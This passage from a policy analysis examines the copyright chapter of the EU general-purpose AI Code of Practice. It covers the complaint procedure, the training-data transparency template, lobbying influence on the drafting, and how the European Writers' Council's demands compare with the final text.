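The third draft removed the exemption for small firms but changed the subject of rightsholders' complaints to a signatory's breach of its commitments under the copyright section. Companies could refuse to act on complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because they were repetitive. This could have caused trouble for collecting societies, which might need to send many similar complaints for different authors.

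In the March statement, the EWC and its co-signatories called the procedure "an empty gesture" because the draft did not require companies to do anything to resolve a complaint. In July the drafters partly met this objection by requiring signatories to act on complaints diligently, non-arbitrarily and within a reasonable time. Signatories can still refuse a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or identical to one they have already answered from the same rightsholder, but they no longer have a general right to refuse "excessive" complaints.

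Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* found notable gains in the final Code over earlier versions. But Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry group, said the provisions on complaints had got worse, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The Code still does not require a company to remove a book from its training data, pay the author or even confirm that it used the book. The third draft's change of subject also remains. An author who finds a novel in a dataset that a signatory acquired elsewhere cannot argue that the signatory broke a duty to check the dataset, because the Code no longer contains one. But authors can now complain about more than training. For instance, if a model reproduces passages from a novel, the author can argue that the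 company broke its commitment to use safeguards against infringing output.

### Title-by-title records

A complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", so the EWC considered the complaint procedure of little use without a record of every work in the training data. Nina George of the EWC told Corporate Europe Observatory that without title-by-title transparency, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs.

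George's point holds for most book authors. Website owners can check their access logs for a company's crawler, but novelists can't see a bookshop's logs. Exceptions occur when a chatbot reproduces a passage or a dataset becomes public. Authors could search LibGen for their books only because *The Atlantic* magazine had built a tool for it, which Corporate Europe Observatory used to find at least two of its own books.

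The training-content template, which the AI Office published on 24 July 2025, does not require a list of works. According to the European Commission's July 2026 reply to the European Parliament, a provider must describe its public and private datasets and list all the large public ones. For material scraped from the web, it must name its crawlers and give the collection period, a description of the content and the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

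An author might therefore learn that a company had scraped a particular bookshop's website, but not whether it had copied the page with the author's novel. If the bookshop falls outside the top 10%, the author might not even learn that its website was scraped. The names of large public datasets are more useful, because an outsider may be able to search those datasets for a title. A company that trained on LibGen would arguably have to name it.

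According to the EWC, the template "actively prevents" authors from enforcing their rights in individual works. The federations had written in March that public, title-specific documentation was the most essential element of the AI Act for authors. But the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", and under recital 107 this should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections. Under the same recital, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights. This is the best argument for more detail, but the wording as a whole does not support a legal duty to list every title.

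The same recital requires the AI Office to take account of trade secrets. A company's choice and mix of training data can affect how well its model performs, and a complete list would show competitors what it used. The March coalition replied that detailed disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort", and that companies should not misuse trade secrecy to hide infringements.

A company could fairly easily list the books in an e-book collection, which usually comes with titles and authors' names. Listing the books in scraped web pages is harder, because the pages contain extracts, quotations and unlabelled copies. A company could record each page's address, but it could not always work out from the address which books the page contained.

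Providers could give authors or regulators more information without publishing everything. The first draft would have required signatories to keep information about their data sources and authorisations and give it to the AI Office on request. That would have protected trade secrets but told authors nothing directly. The Commission now recommends that providers answer rightsholders' questions about the use of their works from specific internet domains. An answer about one novel would reveal little about a company's overall data, but providers can refuse to answer. An author can also ask a court to order disclosure under the 2004 enforcement directive, but must first start infringement proceedings.

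The Commission told Parliament that it would explore further ways to help rightsholders get the information they need, but gave no figures for complaints received or resolved under the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that when the AI Office met signatories on 17 July 2026, the copyright discussion was about crawlers and opt-outs. It does not mention complaints. A year after the final text appeared, there was thus little public evidence of whether the procedure had helped any author.

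## How much influence rightsholders had

AI companies had more direct contact with the drafters than authors' organisations did, as Peukert has acknowledged. It is harder to tell how much that contact shaped the copyright rules. The third draft changed several points in the companies' favour, and the final text shifted some of those back towards rightsholders.

### The EWC's account of the procedure

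The EWC complained that it did not know who else was taking part. Its Secretary General, Nicole Pfister Fetz, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. During meetings she wrote down the names she saw on screen, and afterwards she looked people up to find possible allies. The Commission had a list of participants by early 2026, when a researcher requested documents about the drafting, although officials may have compiled it after Pfister Fetz asked for one.

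Participants had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, so a question that mattered mainly to book authors would have had trouble being chosen. Some participants said the Office sidestepped controversial questions. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. To speak about a document, they had to apply for a slot, sometimes before the AI Office had shared it.

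The EWC also objected to the pace. The third draft came nearly a month late and without notice, and the EWC called the rushed procedure "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to Virkkunen. The drafters were also short of time, with about 350 feedback forms from participants on the first draft and roughly three weeks between the deadline for comments and the release of the second. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), even some who praised the process as inclusive saw its speed and technical difficulty as barriers.

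AI companies had their own workshops with the chairs. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had promised to circulate the minutes but did not. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when they were told to expect only minor changes, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19. But the drafters later made larger changes to the copyright rules, making the commitments on opt-outs and pirate sites firmer and deleting the measure on third-party datasets.

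### Two refusals in March 2025

The third draft opened with a statement that it resulted from a collaborative effort involving hundreds of participants. CEATL, EFJ and EWC objected to this in their letter of 21 March. They said the drafters had not collaborated with rightsholders at all and had ignored concerns that the three organisations raised in comments on each version.

The federations then said that, unless the drafters made very substantial improvements, the AI Office should not claim that the Code reflected a process that had considered authors' concerns, or cite authors' involvement to give the Code legitimacy. The EWC had reason to say this before the text was final, because defenders of the Code could point to the number of organisations involved. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, for example, later described the Code as written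 "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders".

A week later, the EWC joined some forty organisations in rejecting the third draft. In the version of their joint statement that the EWC published, they said twice that having no Code would be better than this draft. The signatories included publishers, record companies, film producers and news agencies as well as authors and performers, so the objection extended beyond people who feared losing work to AI.

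Preferring no Code was coherent, because the AI Act's copyright duties would have applied anyway and the Act allows the Commission to set common rules itself if a code is not finished or is inadequate. But authors could not count on better rules from the Commission, which took the view that the text and data mining exception covers AI training. The coalition also left room for agreement, saying that the draft should not be approved "without substantial improvements".

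### The lobbying investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory published its joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed people involved in drafting the code, some of them anonymously, and analysed lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to Member States.

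The AI Office reportedly approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of a reported list of those invited to the provider workshops. The list also included some European developers, such as Mistral AI. The remaining 350 or so organisations could not attend those workshops. The EWC later put the number of participants at more than 1,400, counting individuals as well as organisations.

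The investigation also compared the companies' requests with the third draft. Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be on the list of risks companies must assess. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks for potential consideration. This is the investigation's best evidence of influence, but it concerns the safety rules, and different experts drafted the copyright rules.

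The two companies had opposed the copyright measures on third-party datasets and lawful access, and the third draft weakened both. The industry federation BusinessEurope had told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter. A non-profit representative said that industry resistance on other issues was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. Someone else may have persuaded the drafters, or they may have relied on their own reading of the law. COMMUNIA, which is not an industry group, had also asked them to remove the measures against infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasted an earlier ban on "copyright infringing uses of the model" with a later promise of reasonable efforts to reduce infringing output, but the ban is about what users do with a model and the promise is about what the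 model produces.

The European Writers' Council (EWC) welcomed the investigation in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) and confirmed that Pfister Fetz and Nina George had spoken to the investigators. The investigators' report therefore does not independently confirm the EWC's account, but the lobby papers and the list of invited companies are separate evidence.

In June 2025 the two groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint was about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The groups argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone had worked with Microsoft to introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells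 generative AI services. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions.

The consultants' business ties could have affected authors because, according to insiders, the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. But the groups did not show that the consultants had distorted anyone's comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

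The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* does not list it among the year's key inquiries. None of the three AI inquiries the Ombudsman had open in May 2026 was about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. Even a finding against the Commission would have concerned the consultants' contract, not whether rightsholders had a fair hearing.

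### Why companies had their own workshops

At a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other organisations did outnumber developers by about ten to one. This could help them in a Slido vote, but not in the workshops that only developers could attend.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part on equal terms and by the same routes (Kroet 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. Peukert has since described the providers' position as privileged and said that other participants had live contact with the chairs only in four plenary sessions, where few could speak. He was one of the drafters and had an interest in defending the process, which makes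 his admission more credible.

Regnier gave no reason for the workshops, but Peukert offered three. The AI Act says that providers may be invited "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society and other stakeholders "may support the process". Only providers have to comply with the duties, and only they can sign the code. They also know best how their technology works.

The first reason weakens one of the EWC's arguments. In March the three federations had written that the Act expressly allowed them to participate in drawing up the Code as "relevant stakeholders", but the Act gives such stakeholders only a supporting role. That wording did not prevent the AI Office from holding a similar workshop for rightsholders, though. The federations had a good case for one, since the copyright duties are meant to help authors enforce their rights. Authors and publishers could also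 have added to what companies know about how crawlers read websites, because they know who controls a website and where an e-book carries its opt-out.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise. The AI Office had included civil society, though the Act did not require it to, and had given providers direct access to the chairs.

### Peukert's meetings

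Peukert could also meet people individually, and he has said the chairs were free to see any stakeholder who asked. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*, which only partly shows who did, records nine meetings with AI companies and five with rightsholders or their associations.

| Subject | AI companies | Rightsholders |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | OpenAI, Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney | Getty Images, Deutsche Presse-Agentur |
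| Third draft | Hugging Face, OpenAI, Alibaba | International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP), Deutsche Presse-Agentur, International Association of STM Publishers (STM) |

The count excludes two meetings, on 16 January and 16 April 2025, for which no organisation is given. It also excludes conference talks, governments, academics, the digital rights group Open Future, and two technology business associations, AI Chamber and Bitkom. Including the two associations would make the total eleven to five, which is arguably a fairer comparison because ICMP and STM are also associations.

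The imbalance was greatest while the drafters were revising the second draft, when AI companies had six meetings and rightsholders had two. The third draft weakened the measures on datasets and lawful access. During discussions of that draft, the two groups had the same number of meetings, and the final text contained firmer commitments. This pattern fits the view that the meetings influenced the text, but there were too few of them to prove it, and the drafters received written comments from many more organisations.

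The EWC does not appear on the list, and Peukert recorded no individual meeting with any other organisation of writers or translators. The rightsholders he met were an image agency, a news agency and publishers' associations. He did speak about the first draft at a conference of Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations.

The list does not show who asked for each meeting, how long it lasted, what was said or whether Peukert turned anyone down. It covers only Peukert's meetings, not those of his co-drafter Castets-Renard, and excludes the workshops and plenaries. The EWC may never have asked for a meeting, and neither its March letter nor its July position mentions being refused one.

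Rightsholder groups that got a meeting were not always satisfied. Peukert discussed the third draft with ICMP on 24 March, and four days later ICMP signed the statement that having no Code would be better than that draft. STM signed too, but Peukert still met with it in May, so rejecting the draft did not end STM's access.

Another dispute concerned the last weeks of drafting. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access. George later said that providers had received the final draft before Member States did. Peukert discussed the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments between 25 and 27 June, two weeks before publication. Some governments therefore saw it early, but this doesn't establish whether companies had seen it first.

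### Who could block the Code

Companies also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Virkkunen had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", and the US government had sent the Commission a letter criticising it.

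Peukert's account supports the view that rightsholders had less influence because they were not potential signatories. The chairs did not need a consensus, and he has said that they adopted some rules that most stakeholders rejected. But the Code did need companies willing to sign it and a positive assessment from the AI Office and the AI Board. According to Peukert, the finished text therefore already reflected the "red lines" of the key actors, meaning the chairs, the providers, the Commission and the Board. He did not include rightsholders, who could criticise the Code or persuade governments to oppose it, but could not influence it by refusing to sign.

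Outsiders may have to wait some time to learn much more about what happened in private. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

### What the EWC got

The EWC's requests and the final Code compare as follows.

| What the EWC wanted | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification that the mining exceptions do not cover generative AI | Does not interpret copyright law | Not met |
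| Firm duties instead of "best" or "reasonable efforts" | Firm commitments on opt-outs and pirate sites | Largely met |
| Respect for opt-outs beyond robots.txt | Only standardised or generally agreed protocols | Partly met |
| Published information about crawlers | Required | Met |
| No privileges for small firms | Same duty to respect opt-outs | Largely met |
| Protection from lower search visibility after an opt-out | Encouraged only | Not met |
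| Exclusion of all pirate sites | Only officially recognised sites, and only when crawling | Partly met |
| Checks on third-party datasets | No duty to check | Not met |
| A complaint procedure that leads to action | Company must act, but no set remedy | Partly met |
| Title-by-title records | Not required | Not met |
| A bar on using works from before June 2021 | Not included | Not met |

The EWC was most successful when it asked for firmer wording or general information. Most of its unsuccessful requests would have required companies to trace individual works or investigate where their data came from. Those requirements would have been the most useful to an author trying to prove that a company had used a particular book.

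The EWC's influence on its gains is at least as hard to establish as the companies' influence on its losses. Many other organisations had also attacked the "best efforts" wording. Some governments had called for changes too, and Spain wanted a comprehensive revision, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The AI Office said it was postponing the Code to allow longer feedback cycles, as all stakeholders had requested. The delay gave critics of the third draft some of the time they had said they lacked.

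### The July 2025 verdict

In its position of 25 July, the European Writers' Council acknowledged two improvements. Binding commitments had replaced wording such as "reasonable" or "best efforts", and companies had to take effective measures to prevent output that infringes copyright.

The measure on output gives authors some protection even when they cannot find out what a company trained on. The Code calls for appropriate and proportionate safeguards, which is softer wording than the EWC's summary. Monika Pfundmeier, a vice president of the EWC, described the measure as an attack on the AI industry's model of imitating and reproducing authors' work, but doubted that the five biggest companies would comply. Copyright generally protects what an author wrote and not the author's style, so a model could still produce a new story in a novelist's manner without breaking this commitment.

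The EWC said the Code was "not even a compromise" and was useless for most of the interests of authors and other rightsholders. George called the procedure "a pseudo-democratic illusion". The EWC also complained that the safety chapter ignored risks to authors' rights and that signatories would have a year's grace before facing penalties. It asked Member States to improve the Code and the training-content template or object to them.

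Authors gained more than the verdict suggests, given the improvements the EWC had itself listed. But it is reasonable to judge a code by whether it helps an author find and challenge the use of a particular book, and by that test the EWC did not get its most important requests.

The EWC's appeal to Member States failed. On 1 August, a week after the appeal, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the Member States sit, judged the Code adequate in published assessments. Twenty-six companies responded to the invitation to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha accepted the copyright chapter with the rest of the Code, while xAI and Meta did not.
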